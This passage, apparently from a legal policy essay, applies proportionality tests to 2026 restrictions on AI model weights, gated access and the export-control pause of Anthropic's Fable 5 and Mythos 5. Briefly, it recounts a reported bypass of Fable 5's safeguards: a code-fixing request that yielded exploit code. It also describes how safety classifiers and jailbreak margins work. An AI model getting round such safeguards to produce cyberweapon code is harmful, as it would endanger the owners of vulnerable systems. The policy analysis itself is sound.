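The table uses Alexy's three-grade scale, with equal abstract weights. The loss is certain in each case, and the harm the government hopes to prevent is serious.

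| Measure | Loss | Evidence | Quotient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ban for all companies, against hidden flaws | 2 | 1/4 | 2 | Fails |
| Use ban in military and critical systems only | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | Tie |
| Publication ban on a model well ahead in hacking | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | Tie |
| The same ban once equally capable weights are public | 2 | 1/4 | 2 | Fails |
| Testing duty with a short deadline | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Passes |

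A general use ban would deny every American company some of the best and cheapest models available. Brookings sees little or no evidence for the alleged threats to national security. That may be too dismissive, since CAISI found that tailored attacks could hijack GLM-5.2 sooner than American closed models. But a weakness that outsiders can exploit is far from proof of a deliberate flaw. The loss is much smaller if the ban covers only military systems and critical infrastructure, and if the safety gain and the loss were equal there, the choice would be left to Congress. Such a ban should let incident responders keep a foreign model for emergencies, given what happened at Hugging Face.

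The safety gain and the loss from a narrow publication ban are about equal, and a court that follows Alexy would leave such a tie to the legislature. The tie lasts only while the model is more capable than any model whose weights are already public. The evidence of biological risk is weaker, so a government would have to defend both an extreme severity rating and an estimate of the probability of harm. Alternatively, it could reduce the loss by letting developers publish a version from which they had reliably removed the dangerous virology. The loss would then be light, and even the weakest evidence would produce a tie.

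**The testing duty** is the easiest restriction to justify at this stage because a developer whose model passes loses only some time. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after offering hosted access to the model, so a delay of a few weeks would be unlikely to do a developer serious harm. The loss could become moderate if tests took months, or if they cost so much that only large companies could afford them. Whether small developers could afford them depends on the price of the tests and who pays, both of which a legislator could set in the law.

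A refusal to allow release needs its own balancing, because the developer loses as much as under a publication ban. By then, though, the testers have examined the actual model, so the reviewer has better grounds for rating the evidence as weak, plausible or reliable.

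## Who must prove what when the evidence is thin

Several of the balancing results were ties, and most rested on evidence that was plausible at best. In such cases the outcome depends heavily on rules outside the four steps. The burden of proof determines who loses if a disputed fact stays in doubt. The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence has to be. The intensity of review is how closely a court or other reviewer checks the judgement of the body that imposed the restriction.

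### How the same ban can pass or fail

Suppose a government forbids a developer to publish a model, and the case turns on one question of fact. Would the ban keep the model's hacking ability from criminals for at least six months? After hearing everyone, the court thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it would. The regulator's experts looked at the same tests and said 60 per cent. The table keeps these facts fixed and changes only the rules. (Real courts seldom use numbers, so the thresholds are only illustrations.)

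| Who must prove their case | How surely | Whose estimate counts | The ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | More likely than not | The court's | Falls |
| The state | A real possibility, say 20% | The court's | Stands |
| The state | Clearly, say 75% | The court's | Falls |
| The developer | Clearly, say 75% | The court's | Stands |
| The state | More likely than not | The regulator's, if reasonable | Stands |

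Under the 75 per cent standard, whichever side has the burden of proof loses, because the evidence is too weak for either side to meet it. The court upholds the ban if the state has to prove only a real possibility, or if the court accepts any reasonable estimate instead of forming its own.

The burden of proof matters less when the standard of proof is low. If each side only has to show that it is more likely right than wrong, one of them will nearly always succeed, and the burden decides the case only when the two sides are equally likely to be right. If the standard is 75 per cent, the burden decides every case in which the probability that a given side is right lies between 25 and 75 per cent. The burden also decides cases in which the evidence is too poor for anyone to estimate a probability, as it still is in many disputes about weights.

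The government has to show, to whatever standard applies, that publishing the weights would raise the yearly chance of an attack by, say, one percentage point. It doesn't need to show that an attack will probably happen.

In *Oakes*, Canada's Supreme Court required the government to prove that a restriction on rights was justified, using the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. The court relaxed that standard in 2004, when it upheld limits on what outside groups may spend during elections. Social science evidence was inconclusive on whether such spending distorts the result, so the court accepted a "reasoned apprehension" of harm. A government defending a ban on releasing model weights would find the 2004 standard much easier to meet.

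### What courts do with scientific doubt

Courts in the European Union give regulators considerable discretion on complex technical questions, but they check the procedure. In 1991 the Court of Justice considered a Munich university's attempt to import an electron microscope duty-free. The European Commission had refused because it thought European companies made an equivalent instrument. The court accepted that the Commission needed discretion in such matters, but struck down the decision because the Commission's expert group lacked the right expertise, the university had no chance to present its case, and the stated reasons were inadequate.

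The leading case on acting before the science is settled began in December 1998, when the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had seen no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm over one of the drugs. The committee had also said that nobody could assess the risk fully without figures on how much resistance spreads from livestock. Denmark then submitted a new experiment on live rats, which the committee said added nothing. The Council banned the drugs anyway, and Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of them, sued.

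In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, ruled against Pfizer, relying on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act before anyone has proved that a danger is real. However, authorities may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". Independent experts must first assess the danger as thoroughly as the data allow. Officials may depart from the experts' opinion, since deciding how much risk a society will accept is a political matter, but they must then give reasons of a comparable scientific level. The court checked only for manifest errors.

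The case resembles the dispute over weights in one important way, because the court stressed that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible. It also shows how loosely a court can apply these conditions. The committee's reply about the rats was too brief to count as a scientific opinion. The officials relied on another body's analysis, but the court refused to treat it as expert advice because that body was not independent and did not publish its work. The court still upheld the ban, finding that the circumstances were exceptional. In the companion case, *Alpharma*, officials had not consulted the scientific committee about the drug at all.

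Under the *Pfizer* approach, a ban on publishing a model far ahead in hacking would probably survive, since British and American testers have measured what such models can do. A ban aimed at biological misuse might also survive because of the written tests, even though the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices. The ban on use is less likely to survive. If it aims to keep out flaws that a Chinese developer hid deliberately, someone would have to produce evidence that this is a real risk, and a comparison with Huawei is not a scientific assessment. How far the precautionary principle covers hacking is also uncertain, because the courts developed it mainly for health and the environment.

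Courts check more closely when a measure interferes severely with a right. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications, reasoning that such a serious interference with privacy left the legislature less discretion and called for strict review. Since 1979 Germany's constitutional court has described three levels of review: a check for evident mistakes, a check for plausibility, and an intensive examination of the evidence. Alexy's reliability ratings use the same levels. Borowski, in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, adds that the limits on review are themselves law, so a court that checks more closely than they allow exceeds its powers.

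These approaches demand quite different things of a regulator that wants to restrict weights.

| Approach | What the regulator would have to do |
|---|---|
| Deference on complex questions | Have competent experts examine the model, hear the developer, give full reasons and avoid manifest errors |
| Precaution | Get an independent assessment that points to a real risk, and state what level of risk is unacceptable |
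| Close review of severe interference | Give reliable evidence that the model enables the harm, that attackers would use it and that the restriction would stop them |

A regulator can't easily tell in advance whether a court will apply lenient or strict review. De Hert (2024), in *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities*, finds that European courts leave both the burden of proof and the level of scrutiny vague compared with American doctrine. A developer who relies on freedom to conduct a business will probably get lenient review, while one who relies on freedom of research may get strict review of the same ban. The regulator's safest course is to prepare for strict review.

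### How much testing a regulator may demand

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, February 2026), Mougan, Morlock and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to apply proportionality to AI testing. They ask how much testing European officials may require from providers of the most advanced models, not whether officials may ban a model's release. The benefit they weigh is information about a risk rather than harm prevented, so their method can't show that a ban is justified, though it could improve the evidence for one.

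An evaluation is suitable if it tells the regulator enough about a particular risk. A good evaluation resembles real conditions, detects changes in the model's ability, relates to a specific danger and follows sound measurement practice. An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing and intrusion into the provider's business. An evaluation is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh what it reveals, given the model's risk, the provider's size and how the provider releases the model.

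Mougan and colleagues compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap because it shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. Each is the least burdensome way to get a certain level of information, so versions of all three can pass the necessity step. The regulator must still choose among them, and could start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if the results show signs of higher risk.

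Starting with the cheap test would spare small developers a lot of trouble, but it would do little for the makers of the strongest open models, because their models would presumably pass it and then need the expensive tests anyway.

According to Mougan and colleagues, regulators lack a clear, scientifically grounded method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. Without one, regulators have to rely more on their own values and may ask for too much or too little. Mougan and colleagues want researchers to work out how much information is needed at minimum, how to tell when two tests are equally effective, and how to make tests cheaper and less intrusive. They also ask test designers to document each test's burden as well as its effectiveness. This would be easy to start, since designers already know roughly what their tests cost to run.

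Nine of the 22 authors work at the EU's AI Office, which would demand the tests, although the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) notes that they wrote in a personal capacity. The authors' definition of balance favours the regulator. Under the usual definition, a measure fails only if the loss outweighs the gain. Borowski points out that this already gives the government the benefit of the doubt, and that who should get it is a substantive question that the test's structure doesn't answer. The authors require the burden to *clearly* outweigh the benefit, which gives the government somewhat more benefit of the doubt.

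### Should the developer have to prove safety?

The main reason to put the burden of proof on whoever releases the weights is that nobody can undo publication. The developer can also test the model before anyone else has it. The developer's interests may also differ from the public's. Commey observes that a developer can gain from openness, for instance by undercutting a rival's product, while misuse harms people whom the developer doesn't insure. Many countries regulate medicines this way, requiring a company to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

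Drug approval is a poor guide to regulating the release of model weights, though. A drug company has to show that one product treats one condition in a few thousand patients with tolerable side effects, but no test can show that an AI model is safe for everything strangers might do with it. A developer that had to prove safety would nearly always lose, so the rule would in effect ban the release of the weights of all capable models without any legislature having voted for a ban.

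One argument for putting the burden of proof on the state is that disasters are easy to imagine. If a conceivable catastrophe were enough to justify a restriction, a government could restrict any model, including one that merely embarrasses it. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that the American government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. A second argument is that the state has information that a developer lacks, such as intelligence on who is planning attacks.

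If the state carries the whole burden of proof, it depends on evidence that the developer holds. A company that never tests whether its model can help with hacking leaves officials with little to cite, so the rule gives developers a reason not to test. And if only real attacks count as proof, the state can't prove its case until after the weights are out, when it is too late to restrict their release.

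A better rule would divide the burden of proof between the developer and the government. Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion, and the two need not fall on the same party. A law could require the developer to run specified tests, including tests on a version modified as an attacker would modify it, and to hand over the results. The government would then have to persuade a reviewer that those results justify refusing release, so a developer that had tested wouldn't have to prove that release is harmless. A developer that refused to test would lose by default. The main weakness is that a developer could test half-heartedly, so officials would have to repeat some of the work.

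The standard of proof could rise with the length of the restriction. A real possibility of serious danger might justify holding a model back for a few weeks of further tests. To refuse release for a year, the government should have to show that the danger is more likely real than not.

Dividing the burden works well for a testing duty but badly for a use ban, because the American companies that would lose access to a Chinese model didn't build it and know little about its training. The government can download the weights and test them as well as anyone, so it should carry both burdens when it bans use.

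### The American advice of 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, in effect put the burden of proof on the state. NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights without immediately restricting the weights. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence of marginal risk to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be, and said that restrictions on access to models "should require significant evidence of risk". The agency also argued that prohibiting releases would cut off much of the evidence the government needed, since researchers and regulators learn about open models by studying them.

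NTIA wanted officials to list specific risks and give each one an early indicator, a threshold and possible responses. It expected closed models to provide much of the early warning, because open models tend to reach the same abilities later, and it called this interval the "policymaking runway". It also warned against relying on a model's size. A presidential order had described the models of concern as having tens of billions of parameters, but Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion, beat the 70-billion version of Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

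This was sensible advice for 2024, although NTIA admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. By mid-2026, the time available to notice a hacking danger, agree on a threshold and make a rule had shrunk to only about four to seven months.

The government has since followed part of this advice. CAISI now tests leading open models and publishes the results, much as NTIA recommended. NTIA also wanted the government to set criteria for which models need testing before their weights are released. Outsiders can't tell whether the administration's framework for leading models includes such criteria, because it was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it in October 2026.

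Published weights have stayed legal. The Commerce Department's newest step is a rule on remote access to advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, which its export-control bureau announced on November 15 (BIS, 2026). The rule may slow the training of some future models, but it does not affect weights that a developer already has.

### Expiry dates, review triggers and duties to collect evidence

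Legislators who are unsure about a restriction can give it an expiry date, so that those who want to keep it have to make their case again. A promise to reconsider is weaker because it doesn't force a decision. The Council called its 1998 antibiotics ban an interim measure that it could revisit after further investigation, but set no end date. The EU never lifted the ban, and in 2006 it phased out the remaining antibiotic growth promoters. The science may well have justified this outcome.

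Even a real expiry date can become a formality. In 2001 the US Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire in 2005. It kept renewing the best-known one, which covered business records, until that power lapsed in 2020.

Expiry is also riskier for weights than for most things a law restricts. If a publication ban lapses because the legislature did not act in time, a developer can upload the files the same day, and a new ban the following week will not get them back. A law could avoid this by requiring a decision some weeks before the end date and allowing one short extension while a reviewer finishes, but no more than one, since repeated extensions would recreate the open-ended ban.

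A review trigger reopens the decision when a named event occurs, rather than on a fixed date. This suits a field where a rival can publish equally capable weights at any time. Officials may be slow to notice an event that weakens their case, so the developer should be able to demand a review and get an answer within, say, 30 days.

Neither device helps much if the evidence is just as thin at the next review. In its 2000 policy statement on precaution, the European Commission therefore said that precautionary measures should be open to review as new data arrive, and that authorities may make someone responsible for producing the data. Assigning that responsibility matters more for a publication ban than for most restrictions, because the ban keeps outside researchers from studying the model. The law could at least give independent testers access to the withheld weights.

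Commey divides the work of collecting evidence among those best placed to do it. Laboratories would report what happens when testers fine-tune a model for harm. Companies that host models would record how often they wrongly refuse people responding to an attack. Security teams and software maintainers would measure how long it takes to produce a working fix after getting access to a model, and regulators would track which substitutes exist worldwide.

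Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House announced in July 2026, could supply some of the missing evidence. It passes reports of software flaws found with AI to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repairs the flaws, which a reviewer would need to know before deciding how long to withhold a model.

### Commey's release memorandum

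Commey also proposes recording this group-by-group review in a memorandum for each release decision. The memorandum would give each group's chance of getting the ability within a stated period, both if the developer withholds the weights and if it publishes them. It would also include the evidence for how well each group can turn access into harm or protection, and the conditions for reopening the decision.

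The middle part might look like this for a model with strong hacking abilities. The figures use Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute, 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. A group with rate λ has a 1 − e^(−λt) chance of finding one within t years.

| Group | Has the ability within six months if withheld | Within two years if withheld | If published |
|---|---|---|---|
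| Sophisticated adversaries | 38% | 85% | 100% |
| Defenders | 30% | 75% | 100% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near zero | Near zero | 100% |

The last column overstates what anyone without the hardware to run the model could do. The figures also depend heavily on the period chosen. A sophisticated adversary has a 62 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute after six months but only a 15 per cent chance after two years, so an official who wants to withhold the model would choose the shorter period and a developer who wants to publish it would choose the longer one. The memorandum should therefore state the period and justify it, for instance by the time defenders need to repair the systems most at risk.

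Commey suggests four events that should each prompt a review before the next generation of models:

- someone abroad publishes new weights
- the cost of running models falls substantially
- users are found to be removing the safeguards
- defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised

These triggers are much more useful after a refusal than after a release, because once the weights are public, a review can change only what happens to the next model.

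A laboratory shouldn't write its memorandum alone. Commey points out that a company selling hosted access profits from restrictions on releasing weights whether or not they make anyone safer, so it may want tighter restrictions than the public should want.

Commey doesn't say who loses when part of the memorandum is blank. A legislature could add a rule that a blank counts against whoever had the duty to fill it. Under that rule, a developer that had not tested an altered version of its model could not publish the weights. A government that had not checked whether equally capable weights were already available could not block the developer's release.

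## The test applied to gated access and deployment pauses

Gated access and deployment pauses mostly concern hosted models. The provider still holds the weights, so it can correct mistakes by closing a dangerous user's account or admitting a harmless user who had to wait. Both measures should therefore pass the test's four steps more easily than a publication ban. In 2026, whether they passed depended largely on who chose the approved users and whether officials recorded their reasons.

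### Who got the strongest models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing could use it, to defend software.

Anthropic gated Fable 5 request by request. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what a user asks and what the model writes. If they detect potentially harmful hacking, they block the reply and pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic treated some biology questions the same way. A classifier can hardly tell who owns the software a user is examining, so it may block a request to look for security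 flaws even if the owner sends it.

The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a trick for getting past the safeguards, will often unlock only requests within this margin and obtain nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained.

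Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 by user, giving access to the Glasswing partners it chose, who numbered about 200 by June. The partners had the model for cybersecurity, so this arrangement apparently didn't help a virologist whose questions Fable 5 refused to answer.

OpenAI gated its GPT-5.6 models for a shorter time. It had planned an open launch for June 26, but at the government's request it began with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes this announcement and a July 8 Axios report that the administration had cleared a broad launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the government vetted the partners. OpenAI's wording suggests a smaller role for the government, since a company can share a list of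 names without seeking approval. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default".

On the same day, the Commerce Department wrote its own list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 again. Two weeks earlier, it had stopped foreigners from using both Anthropic models.

| Model and period | Who got access | Who chose them | Who had to do without |
|---|---|---|---|
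| Mythos 5, from June 9 | Glasswing partners | Anthropic | Everyone else, though they could use Fable 5 |
| Mythos 5, from June 26 | Listed American organisations and their foreign staff | Commerce Department | Unlisted organisations, including Anthropic's foreign partners |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 to early July | A small group of partners | OpenAI, with the government informed or vetting | The general public |

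Outsiders learned little about how these users were checked. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reported much criticism that the administration's choice of "trusted" companies was unfair and opaque.

### The Mythos 5 list in four steps

While Anthropic alone chose its partners, it didn't limit anyone's legal rights. But under the Commerce Department's list of June 26, an organisation that wasn't listed couldn't get Mythos 5 even if Anthropic wanted to supply it, so a reviewer could apply the four steps to that list.

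Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and "all but the most skilled human security experts". Keeping that ability from attackers while letting defenders use it is a legitimate and specific aim. But gated access carries a greater risk of favouritism than a rule that applies to everyone. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and an official with that power can reward a friendly company without giving a reason.

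The list is also suitable, at least for a while. An opportunistic attacker has almost no chance of getting onto it, and if a spy steals a partner's password, Anthropic can close the account. But the benefit ends when anyone can download an equally capable model. For Mythos 5, that happened after just under five months, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. From then on, restricting access to Mythos 5 mainly kept the capability from people who could neither run nor rent Kimi.

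Necessity is a harder question. An obvious alternative is to admit every organisation that applies and can show it is responsible for defending a system. This would exclude far fewer people but be less secure. Suppose that attackers hijack one account in 200 each year and that the provider takes a week to notice. Attackers would then get about one week of access a year with 200 approved organisations, and 20 weeks with 4,000. On the strict German reading, the narrow list passes the necessity test because the wider one isn't equally effective.

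Another alternative is for the provider or a public body to run the model on a hospital's software and send the hospital the results, so that nobody needs a new account. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order President Trump signed on June 2, directs officials to set up something similar, a clearinghouse that finds and checks software flaws and helps distribute fixes. If the clearinghouse worked quickly, it would give small defenders much of the benefit of Mythos 5 without loosening restrictions on access. It would do less for software that only one organisation uses, because outsiders would first need permission to examine it.

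Small defenders bear much of the remaining loss. A large bank may have Mythos 5 and a security team to use it, while a two-person IT team has Fable 5, which may refuse to examine the team's own payroll system and pass the job to Opus 4.8. The executive order partly addresses this problem by directing officials to make the strongest models available, "where appropriate", to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* lists this among the gaps the order is meant to fill. But access alone would not be enough. Volunteer maintainers were already receiving reports of flaws faster than they could fix them, and a hospital with nobody free to install updates would also fall behind.

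Foreign defenders were worse off. The June 26 list restored American organisations' access to Mythos 5, but four days later Anthropic was still seeking approval for its international partners. Axios reported that the loss of access had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. A British hospital has no vote in American elections and, as an organisation abroad, no rights under the US Constitution, so an American court might give its loss no weight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access decisions moving quietly "from open politics into the narrower register of national security". An American reviewer still has a self-interested reason to count foreign losses, because companies in different countries run the same software. If a Dutch port finds and reports a flaw, American ports can fix it too.

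On Alexy's three-grade scale, the harm is serious, and the evidence that the gate prevents some of it is plausible. Most people can use Fable 5 instead, so their loss is light, the quotient is 1/2, and the gate passes. For small and foreign defenders, the loss is moderate and the quotient is 1, which is a tie. A government could break the tie in the gate's favor by giving those two groups a published way to apply, a deadline for an answer, and a reason for any refusal.

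### The order of June 12

The list existed only because of an earlier, much blunter measure. Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence from then on. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Since Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

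Officials had sent such letters before, for instance to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security considers this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

**The order's legal basis** is doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadian nurses and Japanese banks.

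It's also unclear whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, and never sees the weights. The Harvard essay notes that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by distilling its answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software, where people can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as an export.

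In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was somewhat more favorable to the government and found a legal theory at least plausible on its face. He thought export controls clearly cover weights and might cover individual answers that help someone build a cyberweapon. He was much less sure that they cover remote use in general, because the House of Representatives had thought it necessary in January to pass a bill extending them to it.

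A European court would settle this question before reaching the four steps, because the European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on expression only if they are "prescribed by law". If using a hosted model is not an export, the order fails that requirement.

**The reason** for the directive came mostly from people other than Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that his letter gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, by then a former White House official, gave some publicly. Rozenshtein reports that, according to Sacks, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so its report is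 hard to dismiss as a rival's complaint.

Anthropic gave a very different account, saying that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Many less capable models found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

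Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back, but other people can repeat them. The result matters a great deal because the order was based on a rule about Chinese military intelligence, and Chinese officers would hardly need Fable 5 for something that a Chinese model already did.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 he wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that the safeguards were now adequate for the listed organisations. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable because it was meant for everyone. On June 30 he withdrew all the controls. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with officials on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement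 if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Access to both models returned on July 1, though Mythos 5 remained limited to approved users.

### What the public record can settle

Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what facts and technical tests the decision was based on, whether other models had the same ability, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first. A proportionality review would cover nearly the same questions.

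| Step | What is public | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | A regulation on military intelligence, and remarks about a jailbreak | Which foreign use the department feared |
| Suitability | The models went offline, but others could do what the report showed | The government's own tests of Fable 5 and of rival models |
| Necessity | Officials say they first asked for a fix, and later accepted a list of approved users | When they asked, what Anthropic answered, and why a list would not have worked on June 12 |
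| Balancing | Customers lost two models for up to 19 days but kept the older ones | What defenders lost, and how likely an attack was |

Preventing cyberattacks by foreign armies is a legitimate aim, so the only doubt at the first step is whether it was the government's real aim. According to Reuters, the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company ruled out two uses of its models: mass surveillance inside the United States and weapons that need no human control. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models in the same way. These facts are suspicious, but officials lifted the order once they had a technical fix, and they also held back OpenAI's model, so the record doesn't prove a pretext.

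On suitability, the order did switch the models off, but whether that made anyone safer depends on whether Fable 5 could do something dangerous that other available models couldn't. In July the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, since even strong safeguards can have a dangerous gap, but nobody outside the government can tell what CAISI had concluded by June 12.

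The order looks weakest on necessity. If Anthropic did refuse to fix the problem, a request would no longer have been enough, but the department could have issued a binding order to fix it within a few days. The department could also have limited the order to the countries named in its own regulation, so that Anthropic had to block those countries rather than check everyone's nationality. People there could have evaded the block by disguising their location, so on the strict reading this alternative wasn't equally effective.

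For Mythos 5, an even simpler alternative was to let the existing partners, or at least the American ones, keep the model while officials checked the names. Only selected defenders had access both before the order and after June 26. The check may have needed two weeks, but nothing public explains why those partners had to lose access in the meantime. Unless the government has evidence that a partner was leaking access, this part of the order probably fails the test.

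The loss was moderate. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but they could still use its other models. Security teams that had come to rely on Mythos 5 lost more. If the harm the government feared was serious, the quotient depends on the evidence. It is 2 if the evidence is "not evidently false", in which case the order fails, 1 if secret evidence makes the danger plausible, and 1/2 if that evidence is reliable. A judge who could read the classified file might be able to tell which of the three applies, but a member of the public can't.

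Courts may never rule on short pauses, which tend to end before a case is decided. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and a week later the order was no longer in effect. American judges sometimes decide such cases anyway if the government could easily repeat its action, and Lutnick had written that he might do so.

### A testing framework that nobody can read

The administration already had a plan for handling such models when it sent the letter. Under the executive order of June 2, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom officials help select. The public gets access after the partners, so it could wait longer than 30 days.

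The order describes all of this as voluntary and says it does not create mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department showed what could happen to a company that displeased it. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway. This makes it much easier to treat a developer's "voluntary" delay as the government's own act, which the government would then have to justify.

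Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, according to Conner, it was still unclear who may read it and whether developers may also share their models with foreign governments. In an August article for the Center for American Progress, Conner imagined officials naming one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other. Outsiders would not know if this happened, and there is no evidence that it has.

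Like a testing duty, the framework uses a measured threshold and a limited period, both of which help at the necessity step. However, it lacks the published grounds for refusal that a testing duty needs. It is sensible to keep the test questions secret, but withholding who decides, how long they have and how to appeal does not protect anyone from hackers.

Kessler also confirmed that no other department had to approve the June letter, although State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications. Strangely, a single shipment of controlled goods can get more scrutiny than an order that switched off a model worldwide. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after release. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute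 with a fair and transparent process.

### Recall under the EU AI Act

The EU has a statute of that kind. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses may face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

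The Commission can first demand access to the model and evaluate it. It can also begin a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached much the same solution in June, but only after the models had gone offline.

The Act also borrows procedural rights from the EU's rules on product safety. The Commission must state exact grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act at once, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. Ten working days from June 12 would have ended on June 26, the day the Commerce Department let the first users back. A European official who thought the danger was real would therefore have used the urgent route, and Fable 5 might have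 gone offline just as quickly. But Anthropic would have received the reasons in writing and could have challenged them in court.

Under the Act, the Commission may order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act does not attach that condition to a recall, even though a recall is harsher. A court would probably close this gap by applying proportionality, since the Commission could hardly show that a recall was necessary without explaining why a milder measure would fail. The Act also sets no end date for a withdrawal.

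The Commission responded mildly to an earlier model, Mythos Preview. According to techieray's *Top 10 Enforcement Patterns*, after Anthropic disclosed the model in April, the Commission relied on providers' existing cybersecurity duties and supported a staged release. This account comes from a newsletter rather than an official record, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines only in August, so it is weak evidence of how the Commission would use a recall.

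A European recall would also reach less far than the June order. It would remove the model from the EU market for everyone there, whatever their nationality, but would not affect users elsewhere. That limits the loss, but it also limits the protection, because an attacker in a country where the model is still on sale can use it to break into a European bank.

### A pause without an end date

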